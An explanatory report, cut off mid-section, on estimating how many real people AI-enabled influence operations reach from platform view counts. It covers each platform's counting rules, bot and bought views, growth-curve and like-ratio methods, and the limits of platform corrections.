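# Estimating how many people AI-enabled influence operations reach from platform view counts

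## Why a view count is not a number of people

An influence operation is a coordinated effort to sway public debate or decisions while hiding who is behind it. Governments, marketing firms and people who only want advertising money all run them. When investigators expose an operation, they usually want to say how big it was, and the easiest number to get is the view count that platforms such as YouTube and X display next to a post. View counts are easy to add up, but they are a poor guide to how many people saw the material. One person can produce many views, a bot can produce views with no person involved, and the total leaves out anyone who saw only copies that the investigators never found.

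On March 23, 2026, the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), which investigates online manipulation, published *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views*. Its researchers Iryna Adam and Eto Buziashvili had found 26 YouTube channels that posted political videos in English and Russian and appeared to be coordinated. Several channels posted near-identical videos, and eight stopped posting and resumed at the same time. Synthetic voices narrated most of the videos. The channels mixed real news with invented events, such as a Russian attack in January 2026 that had supposedly destroyed the whole port of Mykolaiv in Ukraine.

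Adam and Buziashvili counted more than 1.8 billion lifetime views and 1,965,892 subscribers across the 26 channels. One channel had more than a billion of those views, so if its views were unusual, for example very old or heavily automated, more than half of the total would be too.

The 1.8 billion views are a lifetime total, so they include any that the channels collected before the network's current activity began in the summer of 2025. The oldest channel dates from 2007, and Adam and Buziashvili suspect that the channels opened before 2025 began as ordinary accounts that somebody later turned into content farms. DFRLab doesn't break the total down by year, so the AI-generated videos may account for nearly all of it or a good deal less.

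Nobody outside YouTube can say how many people those views represent, because the public figures don't include the number of different viewers or the countries they watched from. DFRLab inferred from the two languages that the channels were aiming at Russian speakers in Russia and across Europe and at English speakers in Europe and elsewhere. That inference is reasonable, but it doesn't show who actually watched.

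YouTube has a measure closer to a number of people. According to its *Understand your unique viewers data*, a channel's owner can look up an estimate of "unique viewers", which counts someone who watches on both a phone and a computer as one viewer. The estimate covers at most 90 days, so even the people running the 26 channels could not use it to find their lifetime audience. Adding up the estimates for separate videos would count someone who watches two videos twice, and adding up the estimates for the 26 channels would count viewers they share more than once. YouTube also advises channel owners that subscriber numbers, such as the two million here, are not the most accurate way to judge an audience.

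### The terms

An AI-enabled operation uses generative AI to make its content, run its accounts or simulate its audience. The label is broad. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* applied it to a Russian and an Iranian operation that had used ChatGPT. The Russian operation had set up a fake research centre. Antoniuk (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that much of what the centre published seems to have been original work by local employees who did not know whom they were working for.

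It is arguable whether the DFRLab network is an influence operation. Adverts ran on its videos, DFRLab could not determine whether the operators earned anything from them, and the network may be a business with no political aim. There is still a good case for including it. Appel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *How deceptive online networks reached millions in the US 2020 elections*, used Meta's records to study 49 networks that had misled Americans on Facebook and Instagram about who was behind them. The networks that Meta classed as financially motivated reached 27.7 million Facebook users, against 15.3 million for those with a strategic goal. Leaving out the profit-seeking networks would miss much of the exposure, and the people who saw the posts had no way of telling the two kinds apart.

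A view, which advertisers call an impression, is one display or play of an item, counted by rules that differ between platforms. Reach is the number of different people who saw the item or campaign at least once, though platforms measure it in accounts. Frequency is the average number of views per person reached, or views divided by reach.

If ten people each watch a video three times, the video gets 30 views, a reach of 10 and a frequency of 3. If nine of them watch once and the tenth watches 21 times, all three figures are the same, although the typical viewer saw the video once. If 30 people watch once each, the video also gets 30 views, but its reach is 30.

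The universe is the whole population that could have been reached, such as the adults in one country who use a given platform. If the ten viewers live in a town of 40 people, the universe is 40 and the reach is 25%. Advertisers multiply that percentage by the frequency to get gross rating points, here 25 × 3 = 75. The Media Rating Council's *Digital Audience-Based Measurement Standards* (2017), which set out the formulas for the American advertising industry, also allow the same number to be calculated directly from the views: 30 ÷ 40 × 100 = 75. Thirty townspeople watching once each would also give 75, so views and universe determine only the product of reach and frequency, and separating the two requires other information.

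The reach that matters for an influence operation is authentic exposure, meaning exposure of real people who belong to neither the operation nor a paid engagement service. Appel and colleagues moved toward this measure by excluding the networks' own accounts from their user counts. People who see a post are not necessarily persuaded by it. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) treats it as an open question whether foreign influence campaigns move public opinion at all, and even a perfect estimate of reach would not settle it.

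### From views to people

The conversion takes two stages. For each platform separately:

**people reached = views × human share × target share ÷ frequency**

Then, for the operation as a whole:

**total = sum over platforms − overlap + people reached only through undetected posts and untracked reshares**

The human share is the fraction of views that come from real people outside the operation. The target share is the fraction of those human views that come from the audience in question, such as adults in Germany. Frequency is the number of views per real person in that audience. Using a frequency that also covers bots, or one for a single video when the views come from a whole network, will give the wrong answer even if every other number is right. Overlap corrects for people counted on more than one platform. Someone who saw the campaign on three platforms is counted three times, so the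 correction has to remove two of those counts.

Some invented numbers show how it goes.

| | Platform A | Platform B |
|---|---|---|
| Views on known posts | 1,000 | 600 |
| Human share | 80% | 50% |
| Target share of human views | 50% | 50% |
| Frequency | 4 | 3 |
| People reached | 100 | 50 |

If 20 people saw the campaign on both platforms, the known posts reached 130 people. If another 40 saw only posts the analyst never found or reshares the analyst could not track, the total is 170 people, compared with a raw view count of 1,600.

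A raw view count is not a safe ceiling on the number of people reached, even though nearly every step here lowers the figure. The two shares cannot exceed one, and the overlap cannot be negative. Frequency is normally at least one, though a family watching television together may produce a single view (YouTube publishes a separate estimate of "co-viewed" views for this reason). But people reached by undetected posts and untracked reshares raise the figure, and the view count places no limit on how many of them there are. If the analyst in the example had found only a small part of the operation, and the rest had reached 2,000 people, then 1,600 would have been too low even with bots and repeat views included.

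Appel and colleagues distinguish direct exposure, where a user sees a post from an operation's own accounts, from indirect exposure, where the user sees it because an outside account reshared it. One of their cases is Rally Forge, an American marketing firm that ran fake profiles in 2020. Facebook users with no connection to the firm reshared its posts millions of times. An investigator who counted views only on the fake profiles would have missed whatever audience those reshares brought.

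The total is very sensitive to frequency, the number of views per user, and real frequencies vary widely. Excluding advertisements, Appel and colleagues found 175.24 million Facebook views from 36.79 million users, or 4.76 views each. On Instagram, the same set of networks averaged 23.4 views per user. Frequency can be even higher for advertising. *Celebrity messages reduce online hate and limit its spread* (2026) reports an experiment that put celebrities' video messages into the feeds of chosen X users as adverts. The campaign delivered 916,278 impressions to 17,650 users, about 52 each.

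If all 1.8 billion views in DFRLab's total were human and the whole world were the target, the network would have reached about 378 million people at the Facebook frequency, 77 million at the Instagram frequency, and 35 million at the frequency of the X campaign. These estimates differ by a factor of about eleven, even though all three use measured frequencies. There is no reason to think that any of these frequencies is right for YouTube, especially for views that may have built up over many years.

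Advertisers have long faced most of these problems, and the chain above draws a good deal on their work. *Anatomy of Reach in Video Advertising* (2025), from the IAB, the trade body for online advertising, describes measuring reach in stages. The stages start with valid impressions (those left after filtering out bots and other invalid traffic), go on to matching impressions with users and removing duplicates, and end with a reported audience. The IAB also separates gross reach from net reach. A person who sees one advert on a phone, a laptop and a television counts three times in gross reach and once in net reach.

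An advertiser knows which adverts it paid for and where they ran, but an investigator of an influence operation has only a list of accounts that seem to belong together, which the operators try to keep short. Appel and colleagues note that only the platforms hold records of who saw what, so outside researchers have had to use proxies, such as who follows an account. Investigators therefore have to estimate most of the terms in the chain from views to people. A threat assessment that uses a raw view count to measure severity relies on a number that nobody has converted into people reached.

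### What AI changes

None of this arithmetic depends on AI. What AI does is make several of the terms harder to pin down.

The most obvious change is that content is cheap. Current models can write persuasive, platform-ready posts in dozens of languages at marginal cost, according to *InfoOps Bench* (2026), a benchmark that draws on material from Russian, Chinese and Iranian state-backed outlets. Operators can therefore publish many items that fail. Some videos in the DFRLab network had views in the single digits, which DFRLab says hardly matters for the operators when each video costs so little. But it makes reach harder to estimate, because views that would once have been concentrated on a few popular posts are now spread across many little-watched videos and channels, some of which the count will miss. While Adam and Buziashvili were working, some of the channels became unavailable and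 new ones with the same marks of AI production appeared. Euronews' *AI-generated 'experts' front German-language political video network* (2026) covers another large set of videos, on German politics, with synthetic experts on camera.

Machine translation makes the target share harder to estimate. It used to be a fair guess that people watching a Russian-language video understood Russian. YouTube now dubs videos automatically, and the channels DFRLab examined carried its label for automated translations. The language of the original upload is therefore a weaker clue to where the viewers live.

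View counts can also include views from fake audiences, which operators already buy or build. In October 2026 Bloomberg reported that Russian operators were using bots to inflate the view counts of fabricated posts about celebrities and Democratic candidates, a story Political Wire carried as *Russian Bots Manipulate View Counts On Fake Videos* (2026). Generative AI makes fake accounts harder to detect. *Generative Propaganda* (Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues, 2025), a study of how people make and fight propaganda in India and Taiwan, found that AI was useful for communicating across languages and formats and for evading both human and automated detection. An account that writes like a person is more likely to be counted as human, which inflates the estimate of people reached.

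AI-enabled operations are not generally large. Their material is now easy to make, but getting people to look at it is about as hard as it ever was. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) describes a fake think tank with copied academic papers and an index of national "sovereignty" that flattered Russia. Although elaborate, the campaign seems to have reached relatively small audiences. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* likewise found that the campaign's posts got little reach.

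AI may even help investigators a little. *AI Propaganda factories with language models* (2025) showed that AI personas keep a very stable voice from one context to the next. That helps an operator who wants to run them for months, but it may also help investigators link accounts they would otherwise have missed. Each account they link lets them count some of the audience that was previously hidden.

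## What each platform counts as a view

Platforms count different events as views. YouTube adds a view when the first frame of a video appears, while Telegram adds at most one per person every few days. Platforms also change their rules, and the counter under a post doesn't show when. Anyone who adds up counts from several platforms or years needs to know which events each count includes.

### What sets off the counter

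Most big video platforms now count a view as soon as a video starts to play. YouTube has done so for every format since August 24, 2026. A video that starts by itself on the Home page, or when the user hovers over its thumbnail, counts from its first frame (YouTube, 2026). A still thumbnail that the user ignores does not count. YouTube keeps its older measure as the "engaged view", which requires the user either to click to watch or to watch past the "initial seconds", a length YouTube has not specified.

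PPC Land's *Explaining YouTube views* notes that YouTube never published a threshold for unpaid views, and traces the often-cited old 30-second rule for long videos to YouTube's advertising rules. Social Media Today reported 30 seconds as the old rule for views, but YouTube's own description fits PPC Land's account better, since a click to watch counts as an engaged view immediately.

Instagram counts a view each time a reel (its short video format) "starts to play or replay", in wording quoted by Tubefilter (2025). Facebook counts a view of a reel after one millisecond of playback, according to Meta's *Video Insights*. Ordinary Facebook videos had to play for three seconds to count as viewed until Meta reclassified almost all of them as reels in 2025. For photos and text, Meta's *Introducing Views to simplify content distribution metrics* (2024) defines a view on both apps as one appearance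 on a person's screen.

TikTok discloses the least of the group about how it counts views. The analytics company Winnin found no detailed official definition, but its *What is considered a view for each platform* quotes a line from TikTok's website that defines a view as each start of a video, not including replays. That line may describe an advertising metric rather than the public counter. Tubefilter noted that TikTok's counts are usually higher than those for similar videos on Shorts and Reels. That is a little odd if TikTok excludes replays and the other two include them, though TikTok may show videos to more people.

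X and Telegram count views of all posts, with or without video. X counts a view when a logged-in user sees a post, whether in the home feed, in search or on a profile.

### Repeat viewings and copies

X can count the same person more than once. According to X's *About view counts*, someone who looks at a post on the web and then on a phone can produce two views, and authors add views by looking at their own posts. X tells users that the counts show a post's "reach", but advertisers use that word for the number of different people who see something, which the counts don't show. YouTube's *How engagement metrics are counted* lists watching one video on several devices or in several tabs as an example of "low-quality playbacks", which YouTube may discard.

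Telegram's public view counter comes closest to counting people. According to *Junk News Distribution on Telegram*, a 2020 memo from the Oxford Internet Institute, Telegram at the time counted a user once within four days, whatever the device, and again if the user came back to the post later. If people read a post only in its first few days, its view count would nearly equal the number of accounts that saw it.

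Copies cause more trouble because an influence operation usually spreads the same item through many accounts. According to Telegram's *Channels FAQ*, a post's total includes views of its forwarded copies. If ten channels in a network forward one another's posts, adding up their counters will count the same views several times. Similarly, according to X's developer documentation, a video has one view count across all the posts that contain it, so five accounts that share one uploaded clip with 20,000 views may appear to have 100,000 between them.

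When a news site embeds a fabricated X post in an article, the article's readers don't add to the post's view count, so a post that became famous through press coverage may have a low count on X. YouTube does count plays in embedded players, and it lists signed-out viewers among the traffic sources that channel owners can see.

Operators can also buy views openly by advertising their videos. YouTube's public view count includes some advert plays, such as non-skippable adverts and adverts in the Shorts feed, which count as soon as they start. Outsiders cannot tell how many of a video's views were paid for.

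The table sets the rules side by side as of late 2026. A dash marks a point that the documents above leave open.

| Platform | What adds a view | Same person again | Logged-out visitors | Copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | A post appears on a user's screen | Can count each time, including the author's own viewings | Do not count | Embedded posts do not count |
| Facebook | A reel plays for 1 millisecond, or a photo or text post appears on screen | Counts each time | — | Meta's public report credits reshares to the original post |
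| Instagram | A reel starts, or a photo appears on screen | Counts each time, including replays | — | Meta also reports plays on Facebook as a separate figure |
| TikTok | A video starts | New plays count, replays do not | — | — |
| YouTube Shorts | First frame, including autoplay | Counts each time, including replays | Count | Embedded plays count |
| YouTube long videos | First frame, including autoplay | No published limit, but YouTube may discard plays on several devices or tabs | Count | Embedded plays count |
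| Telegram | A user sees a post | Once in four days (2020 rule) | — | Forwarded copies count toward the original |

Some posts have no view count. X shows none on older posts or posts in its Communities, and Winnin warns that only some Facebook posts display one. An investigator should record these counts as missing, because treating them as zero makes the total too low.

### Changes that break comparisons

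Since March 31, 2025, YouTube has counted every start or replay of a Short as a view, with no minimum watch time. On August 24, 2026, it began counting views from the first frame for long videos and live streams too. Older videos kept their existing totals, but their new views are counted under the new rule. PPC Land's *YouTube counts views from the first frame across all formats* (2026) points out that nothing in the data marks when the rule changed.

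The only public evidence on the size of the August change comes from podcasts. Rijo (2026), in *Podtrac says YouTube's new view count overstates podcast attention by 36%*, reported on a sample of 84.2 million views in which engaged views trailed counted views by 36 points. If that means 64 engaged views for every 100 counted, the new counter gives about 56% more views than the old one (100 ÷ 64 = 1.56). This figure may not apply to political clips, but it suggests that the inflation is large even for long videos, where one might expect most views to start with a deliberate click.

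This matters for DFRLab's total of 1.8 billion views. DFRLab published it in March 2026, before the August change, so YouTube had counted views of the long videos under the old rule. It had counted views of any Shorts under the looser rule from March 2025 onward. A recount of the same channels now will give a higher number, and part of the increase will come from previews that people scrolled past. Since April 2026, channel totals have also included views of image posts in the Shorts feed. YouTube doesn't show those views post by post, so a channel's total can exceed the sum of the views on its visible videos.

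Instagram announced in August 2024 that "views" would become its main metric, and Facebook followed on November 14, 2024. For Facebook reels, the change was mostly a renaming of "plays" to "views". For photos, text posts and stories, it also changed how repeat viewing is counted. Someone who looked at a photo three times in a day used to add one impression and now adds three views. Meta kept the old metrics for longer in the interface that outside software uses to collect Facebook data, and set November 15, 2025 as the date for replacing "impressions" there (Lin, 2025, *Page Insights API Updates*). It later announced that it would retire page reach and three-second viewers in June 2026 in favour of "media views" and "media viewers" (Jain, 2026, *Introducing Graph API v25.0 and Marketing API v25.0*). A Facebook dataset that covers these years may change units more than once without any change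 in the audience.

When X launched its view counter in December 2022, it counted views of posts embedded in articles, according to SoyaCincau's *Twitter now shows you view counts for each tweet* (2022). By April 2024, X had stopped counting them.

Counts can also change suddenly for reasons that no rule explains. In August 2025, many YouTube channels with large desktop audiences lost a good part of their views while likes and comments held steady. The technology YouTuber Jeff Geerling's views fell 40 to 50% in a month. In *Digging deeper into YouTube's view count discrepancy*, he doubted that YouTube had merely cleared out bots, though platforms do remove views they judge to be fake. Likes are a rough check, because if views fall by half and likes don't, the audience probably hasn't halved.

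### One viewer, three counts

Suppose an operation posts the same ten-second clip on Instagram, TikTok and Telegram, and one woman watches it the same way on each. On Monday morning she opens it on her phone and lets it play three times in a row. That evening she watches it once on her laptop. The following Sunday she watches it once more on her phone.

- Instagram counts every start and replay: 3 + 1 + 1 = **5 views**.
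- TikTok, under the rule that Winnin quotes, ignores the two replays on Monday morning: 1 + 1 + 1 = **3 views**.
- Telegram, under the 2020 rule, merges everything on Monday into one view and adds another on Sunday, six days later: 1 + 1 = **2 views**.

The reach is one person in each case. If 1,000 people behaved like her, the three counters would show 5,000, 3,000 and 2,000.

The frequencies also differ, at 5 views per person on Instagram, 3 on TikTok and 2 on Telegram. An analyst who applied Instagram's frequency to TikTok would estimate 3,000 ÷ 5 = 600 people instead of 1,000, and on Telegram would estimate 400. A frequency applies only to views counted under the same rule. This is another reason to distrust the earlier division of DFRLab's total by frequencies from other platforms.

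### The advertising industry's stricter test

Advertisers have long known that people don't see every advert they are served. The Media Rating Council's standard counts a display advert as viewable if at least half of its pixels are on screen for one continuous second. For video adverts, the minimum is two seconds. Meeting the standard shows only that somebody had the chance to see the advert.

Public view counters now require much less than the industry standard for video adverts. YouTube counts a view with no minimum watch time, and Facebook counts a view of a reel after a two-thousandth of the time the standard requires. Facebook's old three-second rule was stricter than the standard, at least on duration. Google still applies something like the standard to adverts on Shorts, counting an impression when the advert starts and a viewable impression after two seconds.

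Meta uses another definition in its quarterly *Widely Viewed Content Report*, which lists what Americans see most on Facebook. An item counts as viewed when it covers at least half of the viewer's screen for a quarter of a second, whereas the advertising standard requires half of the advert to be visible. The report also gives "viewers", meaning unique accounts, and credits reshares to the original post. These figures are close to what an investigator of an influence operation would want because they include indirect exposure, but the report covers only the top 20 items in each category and only viewers in the United States.

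An outside investigator can't convert a particular video's first-frame count into a viewable count, because they lack the data on how long people watched, which the account's owner can see.

### Reach in advertising archives

Public archives of online adverts report users reached rather than views. Article 39 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to keep a searchable archive of the adverts they show. Each entry must give the total number of users the advert reached and, where applicable, a breakdown by member state for the groups it targeted. The breakdown gives investigators part of the target share, which they otherwise have to guess from language.

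Meta's *Page Insights* defines the reach of ads as the number of "Accounts Center accounts" that saw them at least once, and describes the figure as an estimate. An Accounts Center account can combine one person's linked Facebook and Instagram profiles, but someone with two unlinked profiles counts twice, and a fake account counts once.

The removal of repeats applies within each advert and not across them, so the figures don't add up. If an operation runs three adverts that reach 40,000, 30,000 and 10,000 accounts, the campaign may have reached as few as 40,000 accounts, if the smaller audiences sit entirely inside the largest, or as many as 80,000, if no account saw two. In general:

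**largest single reach ≤ campaign reach ≤ sum of the reaches**

The gap widens with the number of adverts, which cheap AI-made content tends to raise. Forty adverts that each reached 5,000 accounts could together have reached anywhere from 5,000 to 200,000 different accounts.

Meta calculates its unique figures independently and warns that even a single Facebook page's total reach may not equal its paid reach plus its unpaid reach. Some of the gap is overlap, since one person can see both kinds of post, and some may be estimation error. The EU law does not require platforms to publish views alongside reach, so an advert's frequency is usually unknown.

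### Which counts can be compared

The safest comparison is between posts of the same format, on the same platform, from the same period. Views of Instagram reels and YouTube Shorts counted since March 31, 2025 are reasonably comparable, because both platforms count starts and replays. Facebook reels are comparable to both for most purposes. Views of X posts and of Facebook photos and text posts have been roughly comparable since November 2024, because both platforms count repeated appearances on a screen, though X doesn't count views by people who aren't logged in.

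View counts on long YouTube videos from before August 24, 2026 are not comparable with counts on later ones. If a video collected views both before and after that date, its count is not comparable with either. TikTok views can be compared with Reels and Shorts views only after adjusting for replays, and nobody outside the platforms has the data to do that. Telegram views should not be added to or ranked against views from any of the other platforms. A published total that combines them with YouTube views mixes units. An advert's reach can be compared with the reach of another advert on the same platform, but not with a view count.

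Anyone collecting counts now can easily record the format, the exact name of the metric and the date of the reading next to every number. Readings of the same old YouTube video from July and December 2026 include views counted under two different rules, which nobody could tell without the dates.

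## Separating human views from bot views

In early September 2026, two months before the US midterm elections, short AI-fabricated videos of Robert De Niro, Julia Roberts and Cher attacking the Democratic Party began to appear on X. The makers added the logos of real news outlets such as CNN. Researchers attribute the videos to Matryoshka, a Russian bot network they named after the nesting doll because its accounts hide behind one another. The Insider's *Russia's Matryoshka bots impersonate celebrities in new campaign targeting U.S. midterms* (2026) covers an early batch of 16 clips, which at least eight X posts carried on September 11 and 12.

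Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote* (2026), which summarises a Bloomberg feature of October 16, reports tens to hundreds of thousands of views per post. Some clips got as many as 200,000 views in their first hour and then no more, and almost nobody liked or reposted them. This pattern would be unusual if the views came from 200,000 people.

Several outlets carried these numbers, but the numbers seem to come from a single group of researchers, so the repetition in the press is not independent confirmation. 黃 (2026), in *俄羅斯AI假影片干預美國期中選舉*, a report for the Taiwanese site Newtalk, cites Antibot4Navalny, a project that tracks pro-Russian bots, as the source for the jump and the stall. The Insider's material came from the same project.

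The estimate of the real audience is even less reliable. The Stochastic Parrot's *Russia's Bots Manufactured the Number* (2026), a machine-written digest of the coverage, attributes to Mother Jones a figure of a few thousand X users for one post, which is a lead to follow up rather than a measurement. According to the same digest, AFP's fact-checkers were more careful than Bloomberg about who made the videos, writing only that they "appear to be the work of" Matryoshka.

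If the figures are right, "a few thousand" means 3,000, and those users saw it an average of 1.3 times each, they produced 3,900 views, or about 2% of the total. Removing bot views would then account for nearly all of the gap between the raw count and the number of people, so the accuracy of the reach estimate would depend heavily on how well the human share can be estimated.

### What happened to engagement that researchers bought

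The best evidence on fake engagement comes from researchers who bought it. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026) describes the latest in a series of tests by NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga. Between September and November 2025, the researchers registered 28 fake accounts, four on each of seven platforms, and published 126 non-political posts. They then ordered followers, likes, views, shares and comments from ten commercial providers. The orders brought in 37,814 likes, 27,653 views, 17,553 comments and 16,025 shares, and the researchers identified 30,011 fake accounts that had delivered them.

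The design is useful because the researchers knew which engagement was fake: they had bought it themselves. They checked how much of it remained on each post after four weeks, and how many of the fake accounts the platforms had removed after five.

| Platform | Fake engagement left after four weeks, 2024 | Fake engagement left after four weeks, 2025 | Fake accounts removed after five weeks, 2025 |
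|---|---|---|---|
| X | 61.9% | 43.4% | 82% |
| YouTube | 78.7% | 56.2% | 55% |
| TikTok | 99.9% | 68.1% or 83.1% | 4% |
| VKontakte | 99.3% | 70.4% | 96% |
| Facebook | 93.5% | 79.4% | 39% |
| Instagram | 98.6% | 84.0% | 22% |
| Bluesky | — | 100.0% | 55% |

The published text gives 83.13% for TikTok, but the published table gives 68.13%. The text groups TikTok with Instagram as a weak performer, behind Facebook and VKontakte, which fits only the higher number. But the researchers list TikTok among the three platforms that improved most, which fits the lower number better, although that ranking also covers other criteria. Estimates based on this result should use both values.

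These percentages pool likes, comments, shares, followers and views. Platforms may be better or worse at removing fake views than fake comments, and the test doesn't separate them, so the 43% of fake engagement that survived on X is not a survival rate for fake views alone. A safer conclusion is that platforms leave much of the bought engagement up for at least a month, even on X, which removed the most.

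Removing an account doesn't necessarily remove the engagement it generated. VKontakte, the Russian social network, deleted 96% of the fake accounts but still displayed 70% of the engagement. X has reportedly suspended about 80% of the accounts that took part in Matryoshka, but those suspensions don't show that it has corrected the view counts. Even if X corrects them later, a journalist's screenshot from the first hour will still show the inflated number.

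Fake views are also cheap. The researchers found that €10 would buy 156,000 of them on X, so the 200,000 views on a Matryoshka clip would cost about €13. Meduza also reports that an October 2026 X post by Storm-1516, a separate Russian operation, drew more than 1.3 million views. The post baselessly accused James Talarico, a Texas Democrat, of sexual assault. Those views may well be real, but about €83 would have bought the same number, so the count is weak evidence of an audience.

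The researchers also ran adverts on Facebook, Instagram, X, TikTok and YouTube from fake accounts they had bought. For €130 they got 206,234 views and 200 likes. That is about €0.63 per thousand views, roughly ten times the price of fake views on X. They did not order views for the adverts from a manipulation service, and they expected views to come naturally because the platforms themselves were showing the posts to users. Many of those users were presumably real people, even though the accounts running the adverts were fake. An investigator who excludes all paid views will leave these people out of the audience estimate.

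### The shape of the growth curve

The argument about Matryoshka relies mainly on timing. When people find a post in their feeds and share it, its view count usually keeps rising for some time, at a slowing rate. A jump followed by no further growth suggests that somebody ordered a fixed number of views from a supplier.

To turn that into an estimate, an analyst needs frequent readings of the counter from the first minutes, plus the growth curves of ordinary posts from similar accounts. Suppose a clip shows 200,000 views after one hour and 201,200 after 24 hours. If no bots came after the first hour, the last 1,200 views are human. Suppose also that ordinary posts of this kind collect 40% of their first day's views in the first hour. Then the 1,200 are the other 60%, and the human total for the day is 1,200 ÷ 0.6 = 2,000 views, or 1% of the count. (These figures are invented.)

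The estimate depends on ordinary posts getting 40% of their first day's views in the first hour. If that share were 80%, the human total would rise to 6,000. That is still only 3% of the post's views, so for a spike this extreme, a large error in the baseline doesn't change the conclusion. For a post with 20,000 views in the first hour and 10,000 afterwards, the method gives very little information about how many views were human.

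A view count can stop rising suddenly for reasons other than bots. An advertising campaign can run out of budget, or a large account may repost the clip and then delete the repost. The platform may also hide the post or suspend its author, after which nobody can add views. X suspended most of the Matryoshka accounts, so an analyst needs to know whether each post was still visible while its count was flat.

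Operators can avoid the spike by spreading an order over days. In the NATO test, suppliers delivered about 76.5% of the ordered engagement within 72 hours, down from about 96% a year earlier. The researchers read the slower delivery as a sign of better defences, and they may be right, but it also makes the curve look more natural. Looking for a spike should therefore catch crude jobs but miss carefully paced ones, so a smooth curve doesn't prove that the audience is human.

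### Likes and shares per view

People who watch a video sometimes like it, share it or argue under it, and paid views don't. If an analyst knows how often real viewers of similar posts press "like", the number of likes gives a rough estimate of human views:

**human views ≈ genuine likes ÷ likes per human view on comparable posts**

If a post has 200,000 views and 100 likes, and real viewers like such posts once per hundred views, about 10,000 of the views are human. If they like them once per thousand views, about 100,000 are.

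A post with almost no likes probably had bot views if it supposedly spread from person to person, but the evidence is much weaker for an advert, because people scroll past adverts from accounts they have never heard of. The NATO adverts got 200 likes from 206,234 views, slightly less than one per thousand, and there is no sign that anyone bought those views. The baseline like rate has to come from posts of the same format that reached people in the same way and whose views the platform counted under the same rule. YouTube's switch to counting views from the first frame would by itself lower every like-to-view ratio.

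Operators can buy engagement as well as views, so a high ratio of likes to views doesn't show that the viewers were human. The NATO researchers compared prices using a standard basket of 1,000 views, 100 likes, 100 comments and 100 followers. That is one like for every ten views, which would pass for an enthusiastic audience. Crude purchases are easier to detect because the engagement is implausible. Across all platforms, the researchers received more likes than views, which real viewers could hardly produce. The adverts had 17,442 comments, all of them bought, and only 200 likes.

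Even the buyer of fake engagement may not control how much is delivered. Three days after the researchers ordered fake comments on their Instagram adverts, the posts had on average 340% of the number they had paid for, while on TikTok they received none.

According to *A Russian fake news ring was struggling then it targeted USAID* (Oremus and Jiménez, 2025), 134 of 135 Matryoshka posts in an earlier study drew little attention, and a network of bots did most of the liking and resharing. If an analyst counts the bots' likes as genuine, the formula overstates the human audience even when the baseline is perfect.

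### Counts that platforms later correct

Platforms have far better data than outsiders, so it makes sense to track the views they remove. If a view count falls, the platform has decided that some views were not legitimate.

The most thorough study of fake view removal covers YouTube. In *Fake views removal and popularity on YouTube*, Castaldo, Frasca, Venturini and colleagues (2024) tracked about a thousand French channels for a year and a half, looking for drops in view counts. YouTube had corrected the counts of more than 78% of the videos, and the large majority of channels had at least one corrected video. The corrections came in batches, generally at around 5 p.m. Most came after a video had reached most of its audience, and videos corrected later were on average more popular than those corrected sooner.

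Because more than three quarters of videos have their view counts corrected, a correction is not evidence that the owner bought views. Ordinary channels also attract crawlers, accidental repeat views and other people's bots. Timing is a bigger problem for investigators, because a count recorded in a video's first few days usually predates the correction, and a report published that week will include the uncorrected number.

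Estimating removed views from drops in a video's view count requires repeated readings, and each drop understates the removal if new views arrived between readings. If a video shows 50,000 views on Monday and 47,000 on Tuesday, but gained 4,000 new views in between, YouTube removed 7,000 views, not 3,000. When new views outnumber removed ones, the count doesn't drop between readings, and outside observers can't see the correction. Readings just before and just after the daily batch of removals would reduce this error.

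A correction also removes only the fake views the platform caught. In the NATO test, YouTube had removed about 44% of the bought engagement after four weeks. If that rate applied to views, a visible removal of 10,000 fake views would imply about 23,000 originally (10,000 ÷ 0.438), with some 13,000 still counted. The 44% combines different kinds of engagement and comes from cheap commercial services, so a state-run operation with better accounts might have a smaller share removed. The calculation is useful mainly because the corrected count is otherwise usually treated as free of fake views.

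Platforms may also remove real views. Geerling documented a fall in desktop views in 2025 while likes held steady, so a drop in views doesn't necessarily mean that a platform removed bot views. Reporting fake accounts doesn't help much either. The NATO researchers reported a sample to each platform, and five days later none had removed more than a quarter of the accounts. TikTok cleared the fake engagement from posts that the researchers sent it directly, but left it on the posts they hadn't mentioned.

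### Advertising's rules on invalid traffic

Advertisers don't want to pay for bots, so their industry has written rules for removing them. The Media Rating Council's *Invalid Traffic Detection and Filtration Standards Addendum* (2020) divides invalid traffic by how hard it is to detect. Routine checks can find general invalid traffic, such as crawlers on published lists, requests from known data centres, and browsers that identify themselves as automated. Sophisticated invalid traffic takes deeper analysis and often human review to detect. It includes malware that browses from home computers and programs that imitate a person's clicks, and can include schemes that pay real people to inflate a measurement.

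Confusing different kinds of automated traffic leads to inaccurate news stories. In October 2026, Ukrainian drones hit three data centres belonging to the Russian company Yandex, and a chart from the network firm Cloudflare showed automated traffic from Yandex falling almost to zero. Many people, including President Zelensky, concluded that the strikes had stopped Russia's propaganda bots. Facciani (2026) explains in *The Russian Bots Didn’t Disappear. So Why Did the Internet Feel Nicer?* that the chart mostly showed traffic from web crawlers, which index pages for search engines and do not post replies on X. For the same reason, an estimate that half of all web traffic is automated can't be used as the bot share of a video's views.

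Applying the rules requires data that an outside investigator doesn't have. A measurement company looks at IP addresses, device details, the timing of requests and pointer movements to decide whether a request came from a person. The rules also don't require a platform to filter the view counts on ordinary posts as it filters the ad impressions it charges for, so its advertising reports can be accurate while its public view counts include bots.

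AI agents that browse the web for their users don't fit neatly into this scheme. A list of known bots can include agents that identify themselves in their requests, but it won't catch an agent that works through the user's own browser, logged in as the user, because that agent sends much the same signals as the user would. Such a view isn't fraudulent, but no person is watching. If an agent opens an article with a fabricated video and its owner reads only a summary, the owner hasn't seen the video, although the summary may have passed on the false claim. An investigator who cares about authentic exposure would leave the view out and perhaps treat the summary as indirect exposure. As more people use agents to read for them, every count that includes web visitors will contain some of these views, but no one knows how many.

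### Bot classifiers and the Rogan–Gladen correction

When investigators can see accounts instead of views, they often use a classifier, a program that labels each account as bot or human based on its age, posting times, network and language. The share of accounts flagged as bots is not a reliable estimate of the true share, because the classifier labels some humans as bots and some bots as humans, and these errors don't cancel out.

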